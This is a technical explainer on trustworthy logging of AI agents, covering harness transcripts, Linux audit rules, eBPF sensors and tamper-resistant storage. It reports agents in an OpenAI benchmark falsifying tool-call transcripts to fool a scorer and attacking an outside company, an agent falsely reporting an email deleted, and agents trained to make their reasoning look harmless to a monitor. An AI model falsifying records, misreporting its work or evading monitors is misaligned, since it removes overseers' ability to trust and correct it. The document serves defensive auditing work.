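# Trustworthy logging for software agents below the application layer

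## Where an agent's actions can be recorded, and what a trustworthy record needs

A software agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out on a computer. In most current systems, a large language model (LLM) chooses the actions. It takes in text and produces text, and the software around it turns some of that output into commands. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool can be a web search, a calendar query or a command shell. With a shell, the agent can start any program that its account on the machine may start.

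Logging means recording events as they happen, and auditing means analysing that record later. Agent products normally keep their own log, but the software that carries out the agent's actions also writes the log, so a fault or an intrusion can corrupt both. Engineers therefore also collect records from below the application layer, beneath the programs that people install and run. These records come from the operating system's kernel, the hypervisor that runs virtual machines, and separate machines on the network.

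Suppose a software company asks an agent to repair a failing build, the automated process that compiles and tests a program. The agent runs a script that runs the tests, deletes a file of results and sends data to an address outside the company. The agent's own log lists only the test run. The log may hold only what the script printed, and the script may have printed only the test output. Someone may also have edited the log afterwards. An auditor who has only that log cannot distinguish these two cases from each other or from an honest repair.

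### The path of a tool call

The harness, the program around the model, waits for an event such as a user's message. It then gathers the session history, stored notes and descriptions of the available tools, and passes them to the model as text. If the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments, the harness parses the request, runs the tool, appends the result to the messages and calls the model again. In Pirch and colleagues' general scheme, the loop ends when the model signals completion or the harness reaches a fixed number of steps.

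An operator can record an agent's actions at the interface between the harness and the model, which is often a network connection to the company that hosts the model. More commonly, the harness keeps a transcript of the model's messages, its tool calls and the outputs they return. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines the transcripts of OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant. Each transcript is a file under the user's home directory, with one self-contained entry per line. A tool call produces two entries. One holds the tool's name, its arguments and a unique identifier, and the other repeats the identifier and adds the output, an error flag and a timestamp.

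A harness could log more than this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes audit points wherever state passes from one part of the harness to another, such as when a tool's output enters the model's input, or when the harness condenses a long conversation and may drop a constraint the user set. A single run would need little storage, since a thousand such transfers at 512 bytes an entry take up about half a megabyte.

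To run the script, the harness starts a new process (a running program), which can start child processes of its own. The harness then receives only what the script prints and an exit code, a number that signals success or failure. According to *Agent-Warden* (2026), an application-level log can miss activity from scripts created on the spot, direct requests to the operating system, and child processes that keep running in the background. A child process can keep a log too, but whoever wrote the script decides what goes into it. An investigator can't fill the gap by giving the agent the same task again because, as *AgentLoupe* (2026) points out, the same request expands into a different set of system actions on each run.

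The script cannot delete a file or open a connection by itself. The processor reserves direct access to the disk and the network card for the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, so an ordinary program has to ask the kernel through a system call. A recorder at this boundary can note which process requested what, and with which arguments. A recorder deeper in the kernel can attach to the files, processes and network connections themselves. This catches more, because the kernel also does things for which no program made a system call. *Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012), which describes a recorder for the Linux kernel, gives the example of the kernel starting the interpreter that a script needs.

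Operators often run an agent inside a container or a virtual machine, and the choice affects logging. A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network addresses. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a recorder in that kernel can cover every one of them. According to *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers*, security systems for containers usually rely on the host's existing audit tools.

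A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and runs a complete operating system, the guest, with its own kernel. The hypervisor runs beneath the guest and supplies the virtual processor, disk and network card. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described such a program as "an operating system for running an operating system". The guest's kernel deletes a file by writing changed blocks to the virtual disk, and sends data by passing packets to the virtual network card. The hypervisor can record both actions, but only as blocks, memory pages and packets, and somebody then has to work out which files and processes they belonged to. Engineers call this gap between the hypervisor's raw data and the guest operating system's objects a semantic gap. Another semantic gap exists higher up, between the kernel's system calls and the instruction that led to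 them.

Finally, the packets leave the machine and pass through switches, firewalls and proxies, which can keep logs on their own hardware. For the build repair, the recording points would produce roughly the following records.

| Recording point | Entry in the build example | What the entry lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to the model | The request to run the script, with any explanation in the model's output | Evidence that the script ran |
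| Harness | The command, its printed output and its exit code | Anything the script did without printing it |
| Child process | Whatever the script's author chose to log | Independence from the script |
| Kernel | The deletion, the outside connection, and the process and account behind each | The instruction behind them |
| Hypervisor | Changed disk blocks and outgoing packets | File names and process names |
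| Network | A connection to the outside address, with its time and volume | The deletion, and the process responsible |

### Properties of a trustworthy record

The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), issued for computers that handle classified data, lists what an audit entry must contain at the lowest level that requires auditing. The fields include the date and time, the identity on whose behalf the program acted, the type of event, whether it succeeded, and the name of the object affected. A log can contain all of these fields and still be misleading. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) divide an auditable record into five dimensions, including the integrity of the evidence and the attribution of responsibility, and argue that each can fail while the others hold. A slightly different division is more useful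 for logging below the application layer.

Truth at capture means that an entry matches an event that took place. Suppose the script prints "all tests passed" without running any tests. The entry is false even if the harness copies that line accurately, signs it and sends it to three servers so that nobody can alter it afterwards.

Completeness means that the log contains every event it should. Every line of the transcript in the build example may be true, yet the transcript may still be incomplete. Pohly and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean both truth and completeness. They note that a missing entry can break the trail between two events, and a spurious one can implicate an innocent process. Entries can also contain too little detail. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a call to a database but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action. They also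 prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, such as prior approval by a user, and no relevant entry contains that field, an auditor cannot determine whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. A step absent from the log may never have happened, or may have happened without being recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary to distinguish these cases, but leave the problem open.

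Integrity after writing concerns whether an entry stays unchanged once it is recorded. A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect changes, while a tamper-resistant log prevents them under stated assumptions. Nian and colleagues grade integrity on a scale that starts at none and rises to logs that only accept additions, then to hash chains, which use a cryptographic fingerprint to bind each entry to the one before, and finally to digitally signed entries. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

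A record also has to be available when someone needs it. OpenClaw keeps a runtime log separate from the transcript, and Gruber and Hilgert treat a tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript as a possible sign of tampering. But OpenClaw has a fixed rule that deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours whenever the logger starts or its configuration changes. An investigator who arrives on the third day may therefore have an intact transcript but no runtime log to check it against.

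An auditor needs to know the order and time of events to interpret them. If the script deleted the results before it ran the tests, it may have been routine tidying, but deleting them afterwards removed the outcome. Clocks on two machines can disagree by several seconds, so an auditor who merges a kernel record with a firewall record may get the wrong sequence even if both records are correct.

Attribution links an event to the agent responsible and to whoever instructed that agent. A kernel entry identifies only a process and an account, so if the agent runs under a developer's account, a file deletion by the agent looks like the developer's own. A subtler problem arises in OpenClaw, where the main agent can start subagents. A subagent's transcript labels the main agent's instruction as a message from the user. Such an entry can be accurate, complete and unaltered, and a careless reader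 will still blame the user for an instruction the main agent wrote.

### The reference monitor

James P. Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force has shaped the design of recorders since, although it addressed a different problem. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it, even though some of them might be malicious. Anderson's solution built on the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

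Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter it can control its results. It must always be invoked, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same requirements. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody knows whether it works in every case. He then applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. The operating system could itself be counted as the mechanism, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to verify, and penetration exercises against it had succeeded.

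A recorder needs the same position as a reference monitor, even though it doesn't have to refuse anything. Pohly and colleagues explicitly apply the requirements for a reference monitor to a recorder. If every access passes through the recorder, every legitimate event appears in the log. If nobody can tamper with the recorder, it produces no spurious entries. If it is simple enough to verify, an auditor has reason to believe that the log is complete and free of spurious entries. In *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, Bates, Tian and colleagues pursue the same goals against an adversary who removes records, inserts false ones or looks for gaps in what the recorder covers.

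A log inside the harness meets these standards poorly. The script's system calls go straight to the kernel without passing through the harness, so the log fails the requirement that it always be invoked. It is also doubtful that the log is tamper-proof when the harness and the commands it starts run under the same account. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used agents and found that all four enforced file access control at the same privilege level they used to process input.

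James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) warned that programmers could often reach database files directly and leave no trace in the application's logs. It also described a "clandestine user" who gains supervisory control and works below the level at which the system collects audit data. It favoured an independent audit trail for each major component, because an intruder would then have to subvert all of them, but acknowledged that this multiplies the work for those who compile and read the trails.

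Moving the recorder into the kernel meets the first two requirements much better but the last one badly. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) already describes operating systems of 100,000 instructions as virtually impossible to validate, and Linux today has tens of millions of lines of source code. Bates and colleagues assume a trustworthy kernel from the outset, since Linux gives code loaded into the kernel unrestricted access to the kernel's memory. Anderson's study also mentions virtual machines as another possible base for a secure system, but they may restrict the sharing of data and programs too much for some uses.

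### How far an intruder's control reaches

Whether a record survives depends on which layers the intruder controls. The intruder may be an outsider or the agent itself. Four levels of compromise are enough to compare most designs.

1. The intruder controls the agent's own process and files. The transcript and any other log that the harness can rewrite are open to change, while records in the kernel are out of reach.
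2. The intruder has administrator rights, but the kernel is intact. An administrator can normally stop a recording service, change which events it selects and delete log files on the machine.
3. The intruder controls the kernel. Any recorder inside that kernel may now produce false entries or none, and only recorders beneath or outside it remain independent.
4. The intruder controls the hypervisor or the host machine, and with it the memory, disk and network card of every guest. What remains is whatever had already left the machine, plus what other machines record for themselves.

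How much an agent controls after taking over the kernel depends on where it runs. In a container, it controls the host's kernel and every other container on that host. In a virtual machine, it controls only the guest's kernel, not the hypervisor beneath it.

The log pipeline, meaning everything that captures, buffers, sends, stores and reads records, needs a separate statement. Someone with a stolen password for the log server can erase its contents without touching the agent's machine, and an intruder can control the kernel while earlier records remain safe elsewhere. Pohly and colleagues claim that Hi-Fi collects records faithfully under any compromise that doesn't reach the kernel, but the claim covers only collection. In their experiments, an ordinary program then copied the records to a file on disk, where an administrator could delete them. For that reason, Bates and colleagues count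 the storage, along with the kernel mechanisms and the recorder, among the parts that an operator has to trust. The 1987 guide went further and placed the switch for event recording inside the protected part of the system. It added that administrators should not be able to exempt themselves from the audit.

### Instructed, hijacked or unprompted

The results file could have been deleted for quite different reasons. A user may have told the agent to delete it and send the data out. Someone else may have placed text in material the agent read during the repair, and the model may have treated that text as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and it leaves the agent hijacked. Or the model may have produced the commands without anyone prompting it to.

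The script makes the same system calls whatever the cause, so the kernel, the hypervisor and the firewall have the same events to record, and the same recorder can work for every cause. Pirch and colleagues reach a similar position by considering access control. They regard prompt injection as one symptom of a broader class of problems, and propose treating the model as an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted party whose actions the system must mediate.

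The cause matters when someone has to assign responsibility. Gruber and Hilgert sort an agent's actions into those a user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those of indeterminate origin. Sorting them requires the transcript and the model's inputs, which are also the records nearest to the agent. OpenClaw does not permanently store the full input the model received at each step, so an investigator may have a sound kernel record of the deletion and still have to list its origin as indeterminate.

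## Why logs written by the agent's own software can be subverted

In the build example, only the transcript connects the deleted results file with an instruction. It is also the easiest record for the agent to corrupt, because the harness often writes it to a directory that the agent's commands can change. How much an auditor can rely on it depends on how much of a command's activity the harness observes and whether the command can access the harness and its files.

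### What application-level records contain

The fullest record is usually the session file. OpenClaw's begins with a header containing an identifier, a creation time and the working directory, and the harness then adds a line for each message or change of model. Gruber and Hilgert found that the lines holding the model's output also contain token counts, costs and the reason the model stopped. The harness also adds an entry each time it condenses the conversation. For a shell command, it can record the duration and the exit code. The session file contains the arguments of every call that writes or edits a file, so an investigator can recover earlier versions of that file, but not changes made outside the agent's tools.

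Besides session files, agent runs leave context snapshots, checkpoints and debug traces on disk. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this storage a standard measure in agent evaluations.

Developers who build an agent from a framework, a library of ready-made parts, can often record events through callbacks. A callback is a function the developer gives the framework to run whenever a model call or a tool call starts, ends or fails, and it can log whatever the developer chooses. OpenClaw has a comparable event system, with separate streams for tool calls, the model's output, and the start, end and errors of a run. A callback normally runs inside the harness's own process, so it gets the same information about a command as the harness and fails when the harness fails.

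OpenTelemetry is an open standard for sending such events from a running program to a collector. It groups them into traces, each of which follows one request through a system as a series of timed steps called spans. The vendor Origin examined the events that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exports for a tool call. They include the tool's name, its input, a success flag, the duration, and details of the user and the software version. They also include the size of the command's output in bytes, but not the output itself. Claude Code exports the output only through tracing spans, a beta feature that Origin did not test. In the build example, an auditor with these events would know how long the test script ran and how much it printed, but not whether it printed a failure.

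Tracing can also leave out whole requests. Engineers developed it to find slow or faulty requests, and a sample is enough for that because the fault will recur. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry can and cannot tell you about your AI agents* gives the example of Dapper, the Google tracing system described in 2010, which kept one trace in 1,024. At that rate, a deletion that happened once would have about a 99.9% chance of going unrecorded. An operator who wants to audit with traces therefore has to turn sampling off.

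### Where the harness runs

OpenClaw's harness is a process called the gateway, which runs continuously on the user's computer or on a rented virtual machine. It receives messages from chat services and runs the agent's tools. It keeps its configuration, credentials and transcripts in the user's home directory. An operator can choose to run shell commands in a container with a read-only system directory and no network. Otherwise, commands run on the same machine as the gateway and can open the same files. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also run on the developer's machine when used from the command line, and both keep session files in the home directory. Whether a command can alter those files depends on the restrictions placed on it.

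Exporting events to another machine puts a copy out of the agent's reach, but that copy includes only what the harness sends. According to Origin, Claude Code and Codex both take their export settings from environment variables or configuration files. If the agent's commands can change those settings, the events already exported are safe, but the operator may not receive later ones.

An operator can also keep the harness outside the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the commands run. The harness passes each request to a helper program inside the sandbox, which runs the command and returns its output. The harness then writes the request and the reply to a transcript that no process in the sandbox can open. An intruder at level 1, who controls only the agent's own process and files, can no longer edit that transcript.

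But the harness still hasn't observed the command running. It has only the request it sent and the text that came back. If the agent has gained control of the helper, or of anything else between the request and the running program, the transcript can pair the requested command with output from a different one. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which examines how coding models exploit flaws in their tests, accurately describes its traces as recording "the conversation the harness mediated".

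### Unseen actions, false entries, later changes and wrong summaries

Even if nobody attacks the log, it can omit an action, such as when the test script deletes the results and prints nothing about it. Protecting the log can't restore an event that was never recorded, so the operator needs another way to observe actions, such as a sensor in the kernel.

A log entry falsified at capture shows a command that did not run, or output that the command did not produce. To detect it, an auditor has to compare the entry with a record that something outside the agent's control made where the command ran.

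Someone may also edit or delete an entry that was correct when the harness wrote it. The defence is to move the record out of that person's reach or make changes detectable. An investigator has to rule out routine cleanup before suspecting anyone. When a user deletes an OpenClaw session, the harness only renames the transcript and removes it from an index, so the contents remain. Depending on the settings, OpenClaw may also remove an entry from its separate list of subagent runs as soon as the subagent finishes, or about an hour after it started. Gruber and Hilgert therefore treat a missing entry in that list as possible evidence of the system's configuration.

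The agent's own summary can be wrong even when the log is sound. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate and compromise six agents. A researcher insisted that an agent called Ash delete an email, but Ash had no suitable tool for this. It reset its local mail program and reported the problem solved, while the email remained on the mail provider's server. A complete transcript would correctly record both the reset and the false report, but a manager who read only the report would have been misled.

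Such summaries need not be deliberate lies. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* asks whether a reasonable user, reading only what the assistant told them, would believe that the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. A model collects claims such as "all tests pass" and searches the transcript for evidence, such as a test run. This catches many bad summaries, but it assumes that the transcript is true and complete. In the build example, the claim could pass this check if a script printed "all tests passed" without testing anything.

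### Falsified transcripts at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified vulnerability in a program and return a piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

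*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and, largely with the help of AI agents, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning.

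At least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%, contained falsified tool calls. Some agents had gained control of part of the system that executes tool calls, outside their own containers, and could make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one transcript, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL" and then pause. The recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", and the call returned immediately because the command never ran. The falsification happened during recording, so it required no change to any stored transcript.

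The falsification had practical limits. An agent had to prepare it through actions that appeared in the transcript. The agent could then hide what a command did, but any output the agent received also appeared in the transcript.

Agents had less success changing earlier entries. Some realised that they could edit or delete log files inside their containers, but correctly concluded that these files were not the authoritative record. A few tried deleting them anyway, in case it helped. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent alter the transcript that the researchers were reading. Keeping the authoritative copy out of reach of the agents' commands appears to have prevented later editing, but it did not stop false entries from being recorded in the first place.

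At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. The investigators think this figure is too low, because their classifier applied the definition narrowly. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and also counted some other forms of tampering with the scoring, were around 50%.

Whenever the investigators saw an agent explain this interest, the agent was trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Many of the tasks were impossible as set, and the agents had found a way to work out the flag without using the specified vulnerability. They believed that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flag, so they falsified the records. OpenAI was not running any such check.

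Most of the transcripts were also missing some of the agent's activity, partly because container resets erased recent entries. An unknown share of transcripts also appeared to stop early. To estimate the loss, the investigators took 100 messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could make this estimate only because the board's contents had survived separately, since there was no reliable way to measure what was missing from the transcripts alone.

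The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions. They included only approximate start and end times for each run, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct the rest within the available time and computing power. The investigators estimated these times themselves and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls. Such estimates can establish the course of an attack over several days, but they may not show which of two actions a few seconds apart came first.

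All the falsified calls the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They found no transcript in which an agent had falsified many calls to achieve a larger goal. More serious tampering could still have occurred, because their automated search had missed some known cases and a sufficiently thorough falsification might leave no sign in the transcript. Wijk and colleagues consider such tampering unlikely, because they would expect to have also seen attempts of intermediate severity. They also could not rule out a successful retroactive edit. Their investigation covered events up to 13 July, and OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its infrastructure after that date.

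The analysis is also uncertain because the investigators relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose instances had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no specific case of it lying but were not confident that they would have detected one. The software that reads a log is also part of the log pipeline, and an accurate transcript is of little use if that software misreports it.

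Nearly all the transcripts came from searches for agents that had used the message board, where agents shared their methods of falsification, or had taken part in the intrusion, so the 7% does not estimate how often agents in general falsify their logs. It does show that agents can do this in a real evaluation without anyone telling them to. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a METR report from May 2026 also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including some in which they fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

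In the METR post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) observes that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealment and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. But he recommends treating transcripts as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display them as security-critical infrastructure. The OpenAI case supports this advice because the weak point was the system that supplied the transcript's contents.

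### File permissions and append-only files

The simplest way for an operator to protect the transcript is with file permissions, which every operating system already has. Each time a program opens a file, the kernel checks whether the program's account may read or write it. This works if the harness writes the transcript under one account and the agent's commands run under another. It achieves little if they share an account, since a file's owner can normally restore any permission that someone has removed. Judging by the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, operators have little reason to count on this separation.

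An append-only file gives stronger protection. On Linux, an administrator can set an attribute on a file so that the kernel allows additions at the end but blocks overwriting, shortening, renaming or deleting it. An ordinary account cannot remove the attribute, even if it owns the file, so the protection holds at level 1 when the harness and the commands share an account. The agent may still be able to add false lines, but it cannot remove lines the harness has already written.

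This protection fails at level 2, where an intruder with administrator rights can remove the attribute, change the file and set the attribute again. Doing so may leave no trace in the file. An append-only file is therefore not tamper-evident against an administrator, although it is tamper-resistant against an ordinary account. An agent may have this level of access from the start, because developers sometimes give it administrator rights so that it can install software.

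An append-only file also needs upkeep. OpenClaw renames deleted transcripts and removes old runtime logs, and the append-only attribute would block both operations. The operator would need a separate, privileged program to set the attribute on each new file and to archive full ones. The operator would also have to protect that program.

Moving the harness out of the sandbox gives wider protection against editing, because administrator rights inside the sandbox don't necessarily extend to the machine that holds the transcript. If the sandbox is a container, an intruder who takes over the kernel (level 3) can also reach a harness on the same host. Reaching the harness from a virtual machine requires control of the hypervisor or host (level 4).

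| Failure | Harness outside the sandbox | Append-only transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Action never seen | Remains, because the harness still learns only what the command returns | Remains |
| False entry at capture | Remains possible through falsified output | Remains possible, and the file preserves the false entry |
| Later editing or deletion | Prevented while the intruder is confined to the sandbox | Prevented at level 1, possible from level 2 |
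| Agent's inaccurate summary | Remains, but evidence against it is safer | Remains, but evidence against it is safer at level 1 |

Append-only files are easy to add and worth having, but they address only one of the four failures. They would not have helped with the falsified tool calls at OpenAI, where the entry already contained false information when the harness wrote it.

### What application records remain best for

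An operator who doesn't trust the transcript as evidence of what ran still needs it as a record of what people and models wrote. A user's request to repair the build reaches the kernel as bytes on a network connection, usually encrypted, so a kernel recorder would have trouble identifying it as an instruction, but the transcript contains the text. For messages that arrive through the chat service Telegram, OpenClaw also stores the sender's name, numerical identifier and time of sending. Gruber and Hilgert explain how to use OpenClaw's run history for each scheduled task to separate actions that a schedule started from those that followed such a message.

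The stored conversation may differ from what the model received. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes Yuj, a harness that keeps a lasting record of the whole run but shows the model a smaller view that changes from step to step. Suppose the user wrote "do not delete any results" at the start of the build repair, the harness later left that line out of the model's view, and the agent then deleted some results. An auditor with only the full record would think the agent had ignored the user. The auditor also needs the view the model was given at the time of the deletion.

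Approvals also belong in the application's log. OpenClaw can hold a risky tool call until a person authorises it, and the traces in *Coding or Cheating?* include the harness's decisions to permit or refuse an action. A refused command never runs, so a kernel recorder has no execution to record, but the harness can record both the request and the refusal. However, the approval covers only the command the person saw. If someone approved running the test script, the log shows that approval, but not whether the person knew the script would delete the results or whether the script was still the same when it ran.

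The model's stated reasons are available nowhere else on the machine. They can show how it interpreted a request and why it chose a tool, and at OpenAI they showed why the agents wanted to falsify their tool calls. Those agents showed no apparent interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Investigators can't expect to have the full reasoning everywhere. OpenClaw stores only what the model's provider returns, and the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries and encrypted data instead of the full text.

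Even the full text of an agent's reasoning may mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that visible reasoning is "neither complete nor necessarily truthful". It describes an experiment in which developers trained agents under strong pressure to satisfy a monitor that read their reasoning. The agents kept exploiting the test, but their reasoning came to look harmless. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening in the systems the institute tests before release.

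Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that evaluators still have to read these records. In the build example, the transcript can show what the user asked, what the harness permitted and what explanation the model gave. But to find out whether the script deleted the file, the auditor needs a record made where the deletion would have taken place.

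## Recording from the operating-system kernel

A recorder in the kernel can record the deletion of the results file regardless of what the harness writes in its transcript. On Linux, an operator can use the kernel's built-in audit system or load a sensor through eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the kernel. How much the log contains depends on which events the operator selects, where in the kernel the recorder attaches, and whether it keeps up with the rate of events.

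### From system call to log file

The Linux audit system has two main parts. Red Hat's *Audit system architecture* describes a kernel component that filters system calls, and a daemon (a background service) called auditd that collects the results and writes them to a file. The kernel logs a file deletion only if a rule selects it. This rule would cover the build directory:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -S unlink,unlinkat -F dir=/srv/build -F key=build-delete
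```

With `always,exit`, the kernel checks the rule at the end of each system call and creates a record if it matches. The rest of the rule limits it to the two 64-bit calls that delete a file, within one directory tree, and adds a label for later searches.

When a program makes a system call, the kernel starts a temporary record called an audit context. It adds the files involved as it carries out the call, then checks the record against the audit rules just before returning to the program. The kernel knows the outcome by then, so a rule can select only failed calls, for example. *audit.rules(7)* (Grubb, 2023) lists six sets of rules in the kernel, of which the exit set handles all ordinary system-call and file rules. The kernel applies the first rule that matches, so an exemption near the top of the list overrides a broader rule below it.

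When the kernel has to log an event, it queues the records in its own memory. Auditd reads the queue and appends the records to a file, normally `/var/log/audit/audit.log`. The kernel also counts the records it discards when the queue overflows. An auditor who finds a count above zero can tell that records are missing, but not what they contained.

Audit rules may not apply even when the daemon is running. According to Ubuntu's manual page for the configuration program auditctl, many systems come with a rule that exempts every new process from auditing, usually to avoid a small loss of speed. An operator has to remove this exemption before the rule above can take effect.

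### What the build would leave in the log

Suppose a developer with account number 1000 logs in and starts the agent under a separate account, number 1001. The agent's script then calls the standard program `rm` to delete `results.xml`. The rule would produce an event like this one, shortened slightly:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791363600.412:8841): arch=c000003e syscall=263 success=yes exit=0 a0=ffffff9c a1=55d0c3a1f4c0 a2=0 a3=0 items=2 ppid=4120 pid=4127 auid=1000 uid=1001 gid=1001 euid=1001 tty=(none) ses=3 comm="rm" exe="/usr/bin/rm" key="build-delete"
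type=CWD msg=audit(1791363600.412:8841): cwd="/srv/build"
type=PATH msg=audit(1791363600.412:8841): item=0 name="/srv/build" inode=524301 dev=fd:00 mode=040755 ouid=1001 nametype=PARENT
type=PATH msg=audit(1791363600.412:8841): item=1 name="results.xml" inode=524377 dev=fd:00 mode=0100644 ouid=1001 nametype=DELETE
type=PROCTITLE msg=audit(1791363600.412:8841): proctitle=726D00726573756C74732E786D6C
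```

Red Hat's *Understanding Audit Log Files* explains most of these fields using a similar event, in which a user tries to read a protected configuration file.

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `type` | The kind of record; this event has five |
| `msg` | The time in seconds since the start of 1970, then a serial number that all five records share |
| `arch`, `syscall` | The processor type (64-bit x86) and the number of the system call (263 is `unlinkat`) |
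| `success`, `exit` | Whether the call succeeded, and the value it returned |
| `a0` to `a3` | The first four arguments in hexadecimal; `a1` is only the memory address of the file name |
| `items` | The number of PATH records that follow |
| `ppid`, `pid` | The parent process (the script) and the process that made the call (`rm`) |
| `auid` | The account that originally logged in |
| `uid`, `gid`, `euid` | The account and group of the process, and the account whose rights it is using |
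| `tty`, `ses` | The terminal, if any, and the login session |
| `comm`, `exe` | The short command name, and the path of the program file |
| `key` | The label from the rule |
| `cwd` | The directory the process was working in, which completes a relative file name |
| `item`, `name` | The position of a path in the list, and the path itself |
| `inode`, `dev` | The file's number, and the storage device on which that number is valid |
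| `mode`, `ouid` | The file's type and permissions, and its owner |
| `nametype` | The role of the path, here the parent directory and the deleted file |
| `proctitle` | The full command line in hexadecimal, here `rm results.xml` |

Most of these values come from the kernel's own data, but a process can change its short name (`comm`) and the memory that holds its command line (`proctitle`). An auditor should therefore trust these two fields less than `exe` and `pid`. Red Hat explains that the hexadecimal form of `proctitle` stops a user from writing a command line that confuses the log parser.

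The `auid` field helps with attribution because every process inherits it from the login, even when the account changes. In the example, it links the agent's account to the developer. But an agent that starts at boot rather than from a login normally has no `auid` set. To select human users, Grubb recommends requiring an `auid` that is set and is at least 1000. An operator who copies those conditions into every rule would exclude such an agent from the log.

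With a second rule for connections, the same script might leave this:

```
type=SYSCALL msg=audit(1791363600.655:8846): arch=c000003e syscall=42 success=no exit=-115 a0=5 a1=7ffd3b20a6d0 a2=10 ppid=4120 pid=4131 auid=1000 uid=1001 comm="curl" exe="/usr/bin/curl" key="build-net"
type=SOCKADDR msg=audit(1791363600.655:8846): saddr=020001BBCB0071070000000000000000
```

Call 42 is `connect`, and `saddr` holds the destination address and port. The value -115 means that the connection was still in progress when the call returned, but the log marks such calls as failed. Many network programs open connections this way, so an auditor who searches only for successful calls will miss them. Neither record contains the data that the script sent.

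The choice of rules also limits how complete the log is. The deletion rule misses a script that destroys results by emptying the file or renaming another file over it. For reads and writes, file rules check how a program opened the file, because logging every read and write call would overwhelm the log, according to Ubuntu's manual.

Some records in the audit log come from programs rather than from the kernel's own observations. A process with the CAP_AUDIT_WRITE privilege can submit its own messages, and login programs use it to report failed passwords. Docker grants this privilege to containers by default. The kernel gives these messages their own record types, so an auditor can separate them from system-call records. An operator can also withhold the privilege from the agent.

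### How an eBPF sensor works

For years, researchers built recorders that were faster than auditd, but most required a modified kernel. *eAudit* (Sekar, Kimm and Aich, 2024) observed that operators of production systems avoid such changes because they can cause instability and complicate updates. An eBPF sensor runs on the kernel that a Linux distribution already supplies.

The developer writes the sensor in a restricted form of C, and a compiler translates it into instructions for a simple virtual processor. A privileged program called the loader submits these instructions to the kernel. The kernel's verifier analyses them and rejects the sensor unless it can establish that the sensor will finish, access memory only in permitted ways and call the kernel's helper functions with suitable arguments. The kernel normally compiles an accepted sensor into the machine's native instructions, and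 the loader attaches it to a hook, a place in the kernel where extra code can run.

Each time the kernel reaches that hook, the sensor runs before the kernel continues. It can look up the current process, read the arguments, and keep information between runs in tables called maps. It then writes an event to the ring buffer, an area of memory that an ordinary program outside the kernel can read. This program takes events from the buffer, formats them, and stores them or sends them elsewhere.

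The verifier makes it unlikely that a faulty sensor will crash the machine. It does not check whether the sensor attaches to the right hooks or copies the right values, so a sensor can pass verification and still produce an incomplete log.

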